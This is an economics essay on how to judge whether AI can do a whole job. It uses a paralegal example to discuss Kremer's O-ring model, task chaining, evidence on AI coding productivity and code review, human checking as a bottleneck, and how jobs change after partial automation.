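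The weighted product also multiplies task scores, but it is a kind of average, so a system that scores 0.95 on every task scores 0.95 for the job. Compounding multiplies the scores in full and gives 0.36. Full multiplication only makes sense for scores that cannot exceed 1, such as success rates. Otherwise, a system that is 10 times as good as a person at 19 tasks would get a job score with 19 zeros.

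People's errors compound too, so the system should be compared with a person's record rather than with perfection. If the paralegal is 99 percent reliable on each task and the system is 95 percent reliable, the system is 96 percent as likely as the paralegal to get a given task right, but only 44 percent as likely to get through a week without a mistake.

Current and projected success rates look much worse when multiplied across a series of tasks. Mertens and colleagues projected that by 2030 the best models would reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of the text tasks they studied. If a job required 20 such tasks in a row, the chance of getting them all right would be between 8 and 54 percent.

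Both simplifying assumptions here probably make the result too low. Errors often occur together, for instance when a system misreads the client's instructions and gets every later step wrong. If all the errors fell in the same weeks, 95 percent reliability per task would mean 95 percent reliability for the job. Workers also find and repair mistakes. If a check corrects half of the errors, a system that is 95 percent reliable per task completes the job 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without the check. An assessor can avoid both assumptions by testing the tasks together as one piece of work, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects.

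### Kremer's O-ring model

Economists were already modelling errors of this kind in the early 1990s. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks reduces the value of the whole product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger. As Collins (2013) explains in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, the shuttle had thousands of components and exploded because one minor part, an O-ring, failed in cold weather. Leaving out capital, Kremer's formula is:

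output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value of the output when nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the average share of that value left after a particular worker does a particular task.

Because the qualities multiply, a good worker is worth more next to other good workers. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available workers have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If each firm hires one good worker and one weaker one, each produces 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If one firm hires both good workers, the firms produce 0.81 and 0.36, for a total of 1.17. Kremer showed that this leads workers of similar skill to end up together, and that wages rise steeply with skill. He argued that this fits the large differences in income between countries.

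The same logic applies when a machine takes over one of the tasks. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, the people doing the other tasks become more valuable, since less of their good work is wasted. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 version of this argument, that automation generally complements the tasks it cannot replace.

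Kremer's model also assumes that a firm cannot replace one high-skill worker with several low-skill ones, an assumption that *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes as crucial. This seems right for a surgeon, but it is less secure for an AI system, because running one again is often cheap. If a system succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99 percent of the time. That helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can often run tests on five versions of a program, but a client who receives five versions of a legal argument may not be able to choose.

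Some jobs may not fit the model. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* distinguishes jobs in which one worker's skill strongly affects the value of another's from "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Averaging the task scores is reasonable for foolproof jobs.

### "O-Ring Automation"

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication to a single worker who has to divide a fixed amount of time between tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's blog, sets out a simple version of the model:

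1. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities.
2. The worker has h hours. The quality of a task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. With the hours split equally, each task has quality ah/n, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ.
3. The firm gives k of the tasks to machines, which do them at a fixed quality θ for a fixed rent.
4. The worker spends no more time on those k tasks and divides all h hours among the n − k tasks that are left. Each of these now has quality ah/(n − k).
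5. Output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n−k).

For the paralegal, n is 20 and h is 40. If two hours' work on a task has a quality of 1, output at the start is also 1. When a machine takes over 19 tasks, the paralegal has all 40 hours for the witness statement, and in the model its quality rises to 20. If the machine matches the paralegal's old quality on the other tasks, output rises 20-fold. If it is only 90 percent as good, output still rises to 2.7 times its starting level. At 85 percent, output falls slightly below where it started, because the losses on the 19 tasks multiply. The break-even point, where k is the number of tasks the machine takes over, is θ = ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k) times the old quality, which is 85.4 percent here.

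Gans and Goldfarb call the shift of time to the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism, and derive three results from it. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so it is not enough to ask task by task whether a machine could do the work. Firms may need to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. A worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

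How good a machine has to be at a task can depend on what happens to the rest of the job, and a score for the task alone does not show this. In the paralegal example, when the paralegal does all 20 tasks, handing the first one to a machine raises output if the machine is at least 38 percent as good as the paralegal was. When machines already do 18 tasks, the paralegal has 20 hours for each of the last two and does them at 10 times the old quality. Handing over one of these raises output only if the machine is at least five times as good as the paralegal originally was.

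#### Why linear exposure indices can overstate displacement

An exposure index estimates how much of an occupation AI could affect. One well-known measure, from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. A linear index adds up the exposed tasks, usually with weights. On such an index, the paralegal's job would be 95 percent exposed, and many readers would conclude that 95 percent of the job, or 95 percent of paralegals, will disappear.

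Gans and Goldfarb argue that such indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In their model, the paralegal still works 40 hours a week after a machine takes over 95 percent of the tasks, and may earn more. Adding up the tasks counts the 38 hours freed as lost work and omits the work the paralegal does in that time.

However, this conclusion depends on demand as well as complementarity. Suppose a firm employs 20 paralegals, each of whom collects one witness statement a week, and its clients bring no extra cases. One paralegal could collect all 20 statements, and the firm could dismiss the other 19. That is 95 percent of them, as a reader of the linear index might have expected, even though the tasks are perfect complements. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* makes the general point that higher productivity means fewer workers when lower prices bring in few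 new customers. Gans also lists demand among the questions that an exposure score leaves open in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. The argument against linear indices is therefore strongest where clients would buy much more of the service, or would pay for the better quality that the extra time produces.

#### Testing the assumptions

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for real jobs.

The model's least plausible assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time. Once a witness has signed an accurate statement, spending another 38 hours on it will not make it 20 times as good. The assumption also produces extreme results as soon as a machine takes over the first of the 20 tasks. If the machine matches the paralegal's quality on that two-hour task, the paralegal has about 5 percent more time for each of the other 19. The model multiplies these small improvements into a 2.65-fold rise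 in output, which no office would see from two freed hours a week. The simple version is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

If spending extra time on a task does not improve the result, the focus mechanism disappears. The machine then has to be at least as good as the person on the tasks it takes over, or the output gets worse. The worker can still use the time saved to produce more, up to the speed limit.

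The model also assumes that every task is essential. If a firm can skip a task or accept a poor result, the problem is milder than multiplication implies. The model further assumes that workers spend no time on automated tasks, which leaves out briefing the AI and checking its work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion about bundled automation using a model in which AI carries out several consecutive steps as a chain.

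Finally, the argument assumes that the job's boundaries stay fixed, though Gans accepts that firms may redraw them. In his essay, he gives the example of a hospital that could either combine a radiologist's remaining work with supervising the AI or split the two between specialists.

The history of the telephone supports the idea that connections between tasks affect automation. Feigenbaum and Gross studied AT&T, where telephone operators once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T only began to adopt it in the late 1910s, and adoption took decades. Feigenbaum and Gross found that call switching was connected to nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T first had to adapt the firm and the technology to each other. This fits the prediction of bundled adoption, but it does not show that the qualities of the tasks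 multiply.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason why the first few automated tasks might add little output. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. A paralegal who never drafts a contract may become worse at questioning witnesses about it. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks a machine could do until it can do all the related ones too. This works against the simple focus mechanism, in which giving up a task can only help the worker with the others.

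### Evidence from software

If tasks are complements, large gains on some of them should produce much smaller gains in the finished product. Software is a good place to check this prediction because developers leave detailed records at each stage. They write lines of code in files and save bundles of changes called commits. They then propose changes in a pull request, which colleagues usually review before adding it to the project. From time to time they publish a new version, called a release.

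Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform that hosts software projects. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier and compared changes in their output. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for agents that write code while a developer supervises.

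| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that all the tools together raised commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The commit figure includes commits by autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Without those agents, the estimated increase in commits is about 140 percent, still far larger than the increase in releases.

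They interpret the pattern by applying a CES formula like the one above to each stage. The output of each stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing or testing, to produce the output of the next. The formula fits the autocomplete results best when the elasticity between the previous stage's output and human effort is 0.25, which suggests that the two are strong complements. In the fitted model, the 228 percent increase in code leads to about 54 percent more files, close to the 51 percent observed. Even unlimited code would lead to only 59 percent more files if human effort at that stage stayed the same.

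The elasticity is weaker evidence than the table. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five data points, assumed that both are the same at every stage, and call the result suggestive. The results for supervised agents do not confirm it, because those agents raised the number of files by 187 percent, far above the model's ceiling. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages. That is very likely true, but then only autocomplete provides a clean estimate. The elasticity of 0.25 also describes how code combines with review and other effort in software, so an assessor who uses it for a paralegal's tasks is assuming that it holds for a different kind of work.

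Things other than complementarity could produce some of the same pattern:

- AI may write longer code for the same result. This would inflate the figures for lines of code, though it cannot easily explain the gap between commits and releases.
- A release can contain any number of changes. If developers put twice as many new features in each release, output has risen and the count has not.
- Releases take time. The effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, and a longer study might find a larger one.
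- Developers may not want more releases. Somebody who maintains a small free tool might use the extra capacity for experiments.
- Some of the decline appears without AI. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other coding tools, GitHub Pro and Docker, and the effects also became smaller at later stages. They were much smaller than the AI effects at every stage, so this accounts for only part of the pattern.

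The release figure is also uncertain. Among the supervised agents, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, at 29 percent, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users have no more attention to give. If attention is the constraint, the bottleneck is outside the developer's job, and flat usage is not evidence of whether AI can do that job.

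*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company in detail, whereas the GitHub study covers many developers but gives little detail about their workplaces. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with AI's help. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

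Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

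Developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though pull requests were also the official target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But the company had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, where the gains were concentrated, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

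The bottleneck appeared in code review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. One would expect this if writing and reviewing code are complements and AI mainly speeds up the writing. The delay could also have occurred because the changes written with AI were more complex, which the study could not fully control for.

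If every pull request had needed as much human attention as before, and reviewers could not have given more in total, the number of pull requests could have grown only about 1.5-fold. The company got past this limit by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

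One could conclude either that AI review is a good substitute for human review, so the two were never strong complements, or that the company lowered its standards. There is some evidence for the first view, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a problem. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take years to appear. The company had decided that a person no longer had to read every change, so an assessor who estimated the elasticity from its output would find weaker complementarity than one who insisted that a person do so.

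## Counting the human help that remains

Like the software company, anyone judging whether AI can do a whole job has to decide how much human attention the work should get. The paralegal's system needs a colleague to get the witness statement, and probably also someone to brief it, read its drafts and sign the court filing, all of which "needs help with the rest" could cover.

### Five kinds of help

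| Kind of help | In the paralegal's job | Does a human paralegal receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a remaining task | A colleague interviews the witness and gets the signature | Only now and then, for example during an illness |
| Correcting output | A solicitor rewrites a clause | Yes, often at first and less with experience |
| Checking output | A solicitor reads the filing before it goes to court | Yes, for important documents throughout a career |
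| Setting goals | A partner decides which cases to take and what the client needs | Yes, nearly always |
| Holding legal responsibility | The firm answers for a missed deadline | Yes, the firm usually answers for its employees' work |

People routinely receive four of these five kinds of help, so no paralegal could meet a threshold that ruled out all of them. A fairer threshold would count only the help a system needs beyond what a person in the same job gets. Suppose a solicitor spends three hours a week briefing the human paralegal and reading and correcting the work. With the AI system, the solicitor spends five hours, and a colleague spends two on the witness statement. The system receives seven hours of help, and the four hours beyond the paralegal's three would count.

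The right comparison also depends on the paralegal's experience. A new paralegal may need ten hours of correction a week in the first month, but only one hour a week after a year. A system that needs three hours a week requires less correction than the new paralegal but more than the experienced one.

Legal responsibility probably doesn't belong in a capability threshold, because it takes no time and has little to do with ability. A firm could be liable for the work of a system that never made a mistake. But if the law requires a solicitor to read every filing, an assessor can count those hours as checking.

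*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) divides work into execution, which is producing a first version of something, and evaluation, which is judging whether it is correct and fit for use. Setting goals doesn't fit well into either. The colleague who interviews the witness is executing, and the solicitor who reads the filing is evaluating. Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in an edition of O*NET for how much execution they involve. In a random sample of 200, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, though the coders disagreed substantially among themselves.

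Gan's model assumes that people will always have to do some of the evaluation, however capable AI becomes, because nobody can fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. If evaluation makes up 40 percent of a job and half of it has to stay human, human work cannot fall below 20 percent of its original level. Even a perfect system would then fail to reach a threshold that allowed no human help. This minimum is an assumption about laws and institutions, which could change without any change in AI.

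Employment data do not yet show whether the distinction matters as the model predicts. White-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and Gan found no break in that pattern after 2022.

The five-level Human Agency Scale, developed by Shao and colleagues, grades human involvement in tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale, which draws on the views of 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts about 844 tasks. About 46 percent of the tasks fell into a "green light" category for automation, and a similar share fell into categories where some human involvement was preferable. Assessors should be careful with these preferences, because a paralegal may want to keep control of a task even if an AI system doesn't need help with it.

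### Two hours from whom, and how often

An assessor can measure help in at least four ways: the hours it takes per unit of output, what those hours cost, how much expertise they require, and whether the work stops without the help. In the 20-task job, a person spends two hours a week getting the witness statement. That person might be a junior colleague paid $30 an hour or the firm's only expert in the field, paid $300. The same two hours might instead be spent on forty questions a week that take three minutes each.

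| Arrangement | Hours a week | Cost a week | Who can help | If the helper is away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior colleague, one block | 2 | $60 | Most of the office | Someone else does it |
| The only expert, one block | 2 | $600 | One person | Cases wait for the expert |
| Junior colleague, forty interruptions | 2, or 5.3 with lost concentration | $60 to $160 | Most of the office, but someone has to be on call | Work stops within about an hour |

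The first two arrangements require the same number of hours of human help. If the paralegal earned $35 an hour, or $1,400 a week, the junior's help would cost 4 percent of that wage and the expert's would cost 43 percent. The difference grows when the firm wants to run more copies of the system. Twenty copies would fill the expert's 40-hour week, and a twenty-first would need a second expert, who may not exist, whereas the firm could hire another junior.

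The figure of 5.3 hours assumes that the helper loses five minutes of concentration at each interruption. One person could then support seven copies of the system, compared with 20 if the help came in blocks. The system would also lose ten hours a week waiting if each question took 15 minutes to be answered, and those ten hours could be most of the time it takes to finish the work.

The hours of human help and their cost can move in opposite directions. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives the example of a task that takes a person five hours at a wage of 5. With AI, each attempt takes a person one hour at a wage of 1 and succeeds one time in eight. The expected human time rises from five hours to eight, while the cost falls from 25 to 8. An assessor counting hours would conclude that AI had made the task more dependent on people, while an employer would welcome the lower cost.

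Whether the work stops without human help is the strictest of the four measures, and it is too strict to use alone, because a paralegal's work also stops if nobody assigns any cases. Hours of human help per unit of output are probably the best starting point, if the threshold also specifies who may give the help and how often. Total hours would be misleading because they rise with the number of cases even if the system has not become worse.

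### Several AI tasks with one check at the end

The amount of checking depends on where the AI's tasks come in the sequence of work. Demirer and colleagues model a job as a fixed sequence of steps, which in their data are O*NET tasks. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check and approve the result. AI can also pass its result to another AI step without anyone checking it.

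An AI chain is an unbroken run of AI steps in which a person checks only the final output. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question. AI then fetches the data, analyses it and drafts a report, which the data scientist checks and presents. AI does three of the five steps, and a person checks its work once.

The expected human time for a chain of k steps is:

time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

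Here t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets a particular step right. The person repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. A longer chain doesn't increase the time per check, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as task qualities do in O-ring production.

#### Why AI may take a step that people do better

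Suppose a paralegal has to find a client's records and then write a letter based on them. Finding the records takes five minutes by hand. With AI, prompting and checking take six minutes and the search succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the expected time is 6.7 minutes, longer than doing it by hand. Writing the letter takes an hour by hand. With AI, prompting and checking take ten minutes, also with a 90 percent success rate, so the expected time is 11.1 minutes.

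Giving each step to whoever does it faster takes 5 + 11.1 = 16.1 minutes. If AI does both steps and the paralegal checks only the letter, the expected time is 10 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 12.3 minutes. The AI search is worse than the paralegal's, but using it removes a separate human task. In this example, having AI do both steps is faster as long as its search succeeds more than 69 percent of the time.

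An assessor therefore cannot work out how much human help remains by comparing the system with a person one task at a time. The order of the tasks also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example in which every step takes five units of time by hand and one unit to manage with AI, and AI always succeeds at half the steps and rarely at the rest. A job of 20 steps would take 100 units without AI. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the best arrangement has AI do the ten easy steps and takes 60 units, ten of them spent managing the AI. If the ten easy steps come first, AI still does all of them, but they form one chain that takes a single unit to manage, so the total is 51.

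The model also predicts that the need for help can fall suddenly. In another example, raising the AI's success rate on a task of standard difficulty from 25 to 77 percent lowers the cost of a two-step process from 18 to about 12.5. Above 77 percent, it becomes cheapest to chain both steps and hire one less-skilled worker, and the cost drops towards 2 as the rate approaches 100 percent. An assessor who measured human help every year and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the threshold was far away.

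#### Testing the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on about 18,000 O*NET tasks in 872 occupations. They counted a task as AI-executed if it appeared in Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude. They used GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

The first prediction is that AI-executed tasks come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 random shuffles of the tasks. An average of 1.45 still means most runs were a single task.

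The second prediction is that AI should do less of a job when the tasks that suit it are scattered. Demirer and colleagues measured scatter with an index that equals 1 when no suitable tasks are next to each other and falls as more of them are adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, those scoring 0.1 higher on the index had a 1.4 to 2.3 percentage point lower share of tasks done by AI. This result counts tasks as suitable even if AI would need extra software to do them. Under a stricter definition, none of the three estimates was clearly different from zero.

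The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations, using a sample of 10,708. AI was about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task just before or just after it. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points within occupational groups, or among tasks that O*NET classes as the same detailed activity. After these adjustments, whether AI did a task two places away made almost no difference.

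The results fit the model but are weak evidence that firms use chains to reduce checking. Neighbouring tasks tend to resemble each other, so AI may simply be good at both, and the comparison of similar tasks only partly rules this out. The conversations come from a single AI product and do not show whether anyone passed one output directly to the next task. The task order is also a language model's estimate. Demirer and colleagues obtained similar results with ten other prompts, though the orderings agreed only moderately. They do not claim the relationships are causal.

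The model's more worrying assumption for a threshold is that the final check is reliable and equally quick however long the chain is. A solicitor who reads a finished letter may be unable to tell that the system used another client's records. Finding out would mean repeating the search that the chain was supposed to save. A system can therefore appear to need less help because people have stopped looking for its errors.

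### The cost of the last few percent

A firm may keep people in a task even when it could build an AI system to do all of it. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for. More training data, larger models and longer training all improve accuracy, but each improvement costs more than the last. The firm stops when further accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest of the task. Li and colleagues call this partial automation and argue that it is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run.

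They measure the labour saved by how much uncertainty the system removes:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the case, H_AI is the uncertainty after the system has looked, and H_req is the uncertainty that remains at the accuracy people normally achieve. If these were 2.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the system would save 1.8/2.2, or 82 percent, of the work it could in principle do. If that work made up half of the task, people would still do 59 percent of the task.

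Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, AI that classifies images. They trained vision models in 80 set-ups to estimate the cost of accuracy, and surveyed 3,778 people in late 2023 about normal error rates. Their analysis used 420 tasks that rely on sight, such as inspecting vehicles. For firms that build their own systems, automation was worthwhile for about 11 percent of the wages paid for these tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation.

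The figure depends heavily on who pays for development. When one supplier could spread the cost across every firm with the same task, the share worth automating rose sharply, and the systems that firms adopted typically did the large majority of the task. An assessor who saw people finishing an AI system's work in 2026 could not tell whether the system was incapable of more or the firm had found improving it too expensive.

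Several assumptions limit what the 11 percent figure can say about current AI:

- The calibration covers only vision. Li and colleagues expect the same mechanism in language models because these also show diminishing returns, but they have not estimated it for them.
- The largest model in their experiments had 87.8 million parameters, and each firm paid to adapt its own. A firm that rents a general system does not pay separately for each gain in accuracy.
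- Prices, wages and the tasks in each occupation stay fixed, and the model ignores any benefit from being more accurate than people.
- Human time falls in proportion to uncertainty, and AI and human work are perfect substitutes. Much of the support for the link between time and uncertainty comes from experiments on reaction times and reading. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses may still need to study the whole image.

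Li and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and others that is relevant to this last assumption. In a field experiment, showing radiologists an AI prediction did not always make them more accurate. Later work by Agarwal and others found that it was better to let AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. This could reduce the total hours of help, but the uncertain cases may arrive throughout the day, interrupting people many times instead of taking up one block of their time.

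### Checking as the scarce input

If AI makes drafts almost free but people still have to check them, checking limits how many the firm can use. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. So the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

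They divide work into four zones. The examples from the paralegal's job are only illustrations:

| Zone | Cost of automating | Can people afford to check it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Low | Yes | Sorting a case file by date |
| Runaway Risk | Low | No | Summarising 10,000 pages of evidence |
| Human Artisan | High | Yes | Getting a witness's signature |
| Pure Tacit | High | No | Sensing that a client is holding something back |

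Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms have a reason to use the output anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear some of the risk. The theory would also explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were among the first widely used applications, since a person can check them in seconds.

The size of the effect depends on how long a check takes. If checking the output of a typical seven-hour GDPval task took an hour, a professional who checked everything could produce at most seven times as much as before.

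This limit depends on people checking everything, which they rarely do with each other's work. A solicitor who trusts a paralegal may read one routine letter in 20, and could do the same with a system that had a good record. Checking would then take far less time than in the theory, but some errors would get through.

Some checking also needs no person. Gan writes the share of outputs that get a check as:

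checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do, V is the human time available, κ is the human time each check takes, and G is the number of outputs. If m is 0.2 and there is enough human time for half of the remaining checks, 60 percent of outputs get checked. If the number of outputs doubles and human time stays the same, this falls to 40 percent. If machines can do all the checking, m is 1 and human time no longer limits it. Producing more outputs therefore makes human checking scarce only where machines cannot take it over.

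Gan looked for this pressure at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. The number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021, even as submissions grew, but reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Reviewers may be taking less care with each paper, though the data do not show that AI caused the change.

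#### Can AI check AI?

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers create false confidence because they may miss the same errors as the systems they check. Suppose 5 percent of a system's outputs are wrong and a second system catches 80 percent of errors. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of the outputs are still wrong after the check. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker misses all of those and catches 80 percent of the rest, which leaves 3 percent wrong, three times what a firm that assumed independence would expect.

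The evidence so far is mixed. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed more than twice as many freelance projects as human judges did, as Catalini and colleagues would predict. But when the software company moved much of its code review to AI, developers did not have to reverse more changes. The results may differ because the company's code also had to run, whereas a malformed 3D model can go unnoticed until someone opens the file. AI is likely to take over checking first where the result can be tested independently.

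If AI does take over checking, there is much less reason to treat checking as a permanent bottleneck. People might stay involved because courts and insurers want someone to be answerable, but one person could answer for a great many outputs without reading them. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect companies to sell insurance against AI errors.

The number of people able to check an AI system's work could also fall. Catalini and colleagues argue that junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of future checkers. In Gan's model, this effect appears years later, when the missing juniors would have become senior, though Gan describes the prediction as untested. If it is right, two hours of expert help could become harder to find even if the system that needs it hasn't changed.

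### What a threshold has to say about help

A threshold that allows some help is testable only if two assessors could watch the same trial and agree on whether the help stayed within the limit. For the paralegal's job, the wording might be:

*Over twelve weeks, the system delivers all 20 tasks to the standard the firm accepts from its paralegals. For each week's normal caseload, people without legal training may spend up to two hours on tasks the system cannot do, in no more than two sessions. Solicitors may spend no more time briefing, checking and correcting the system than they spend on a paralegal with one year's experience.*

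The 19-of-20 system can pass if a junior colleague can get the witness statements, and it fails if only the expert can. Someone who thinks any remaining task should disqualify a system can change the two hours to zero, but the threshold has to specify a number.

The trial would need a log of every human intervention, with the time taken, the person's role and the reason. Writing prompts and restarting failed attempts count as help. The assessor should also repeat part of the trial with less help. If the quality holds up, the system did not need the help that was removed, and people were giving it out of habit or caution.

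The wording also has to cover errors that nobody noticed, because otherwise a firm could meet the limit on solicitors' time by telling them to stop checking the work. Independent experts could recheck a random sample of the finished work, including the records and sources behind it, and compare the error rate with that of human paralegals. An AI checker could then count as part of the system, because the sample would show whether it was catching the errors.

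## How a job changes once most of it is automated

If an AI system can do 19 of the paralegal's 20 tasks, the firm has little reason to keep the job as it is. It will probably give the paralegal other work, or give the remaining task, the witness statements, to somebody else. The job may therefore have changed by the end of a twelve-week trial of the original 20 tasks, and an assessor would have to choose which version of it to use.

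### Three outcomes for the paralegal

Suppose 20 firms each employ one paralegal for 40 hours a week, 800 hours in all, and every firm buys the same system.

In the first outcome, clients bring far more cases, and each paralegal spends the whole week getting witness statements. (A paralegal could also spend longer on each statement, which is the shift of time that Gans and Goldfarb model.) Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted something like this in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans discusses this remark and points out that the firm might instead need fewer people.

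In the second outcome, the number of cases stays the same and the paralegals take on 38 hours of new tasks that the system cannot do, such as visiting elderly clients at home and sitting with them at hearings.

In the third, the 20 firms share one specialist, who collects all 20 statements each week, and nobody works as a paralegal any more.

| Outcome | Hours people work each week | Share of the original 20 tasks the system can do | Share of the tasks people now do that the system can do |
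|---|---|---|---|
| More cases | 800 | 95% | 0% |
| New tasks | 800 | 95% | 0% |
| One specialist | 40 | 95% | 0% |

The AI system is the same in the first and third outcomes, and in both it cannot get a signature from a witness. The outcomes differ because clients bring different numbers of cases and the firms divide up the work differently. Yet many people would say that AI has done the job in the third outcome, because the job no longer exists, but not in the first, because every paralegal still works full time.

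Neither task list distinguishes the outcomes, because the share of tasks that machines can do is the same in all of them. That share is 95 percent on the original list and zero on a list of what people now do, since employers tend to give people the tasks that machines cannot do.

Once an AI system has automated most of a job, a threshold that mentions "the job" could mean three different things. It could mean the job as it was before the system arrived, most of which the system now does. It could mean the job that somebody holds on the day of the test, which consists of the tasks the system doesn't do. Or it could mean the service that the client pays for, whoever provides it, and the system does most but not all of that. The OpenAI Charter doesn't specify which version of "economically valuable work" it means.

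### Whether the remaining job is harder or easier

The 20 tasks also differ in how much training they require, so the effect on the job depends on which ones the system takes over. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish a job's expert tasks, which require specialised knowledge, from tasks that most workers could do. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay tends to rise and employment tends to fall. If the machine takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify, so pay tends to fall and employment tends to rise.

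Autor and Thompson's main example compares two occupations that seemed equally exposed to computers around 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled accounts, and inventory clerks checked stock and worked out prices. Much of both jobs was routine, and Autor and Thompson note that earlier models predicted the two would fare similarly. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Handheld scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing calculations, leaving inventory clerks mainly with counting and stocking.

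The table combines the framework's predictions, as given in lecture slides from MIT (2026), with the changes in employment and real hourly wages between 1980 and 2018.

| | Machines take over easier tasks (accounting clerks) | Machines take over harder tasks (inventory clerks) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise the job requires | Rises | Falls |
| Predicted wages | Rise | Stay flat or fall |
| Actual wages | +39% | −13% |
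| Predicted employment | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Actual employment | −32% | +175% |

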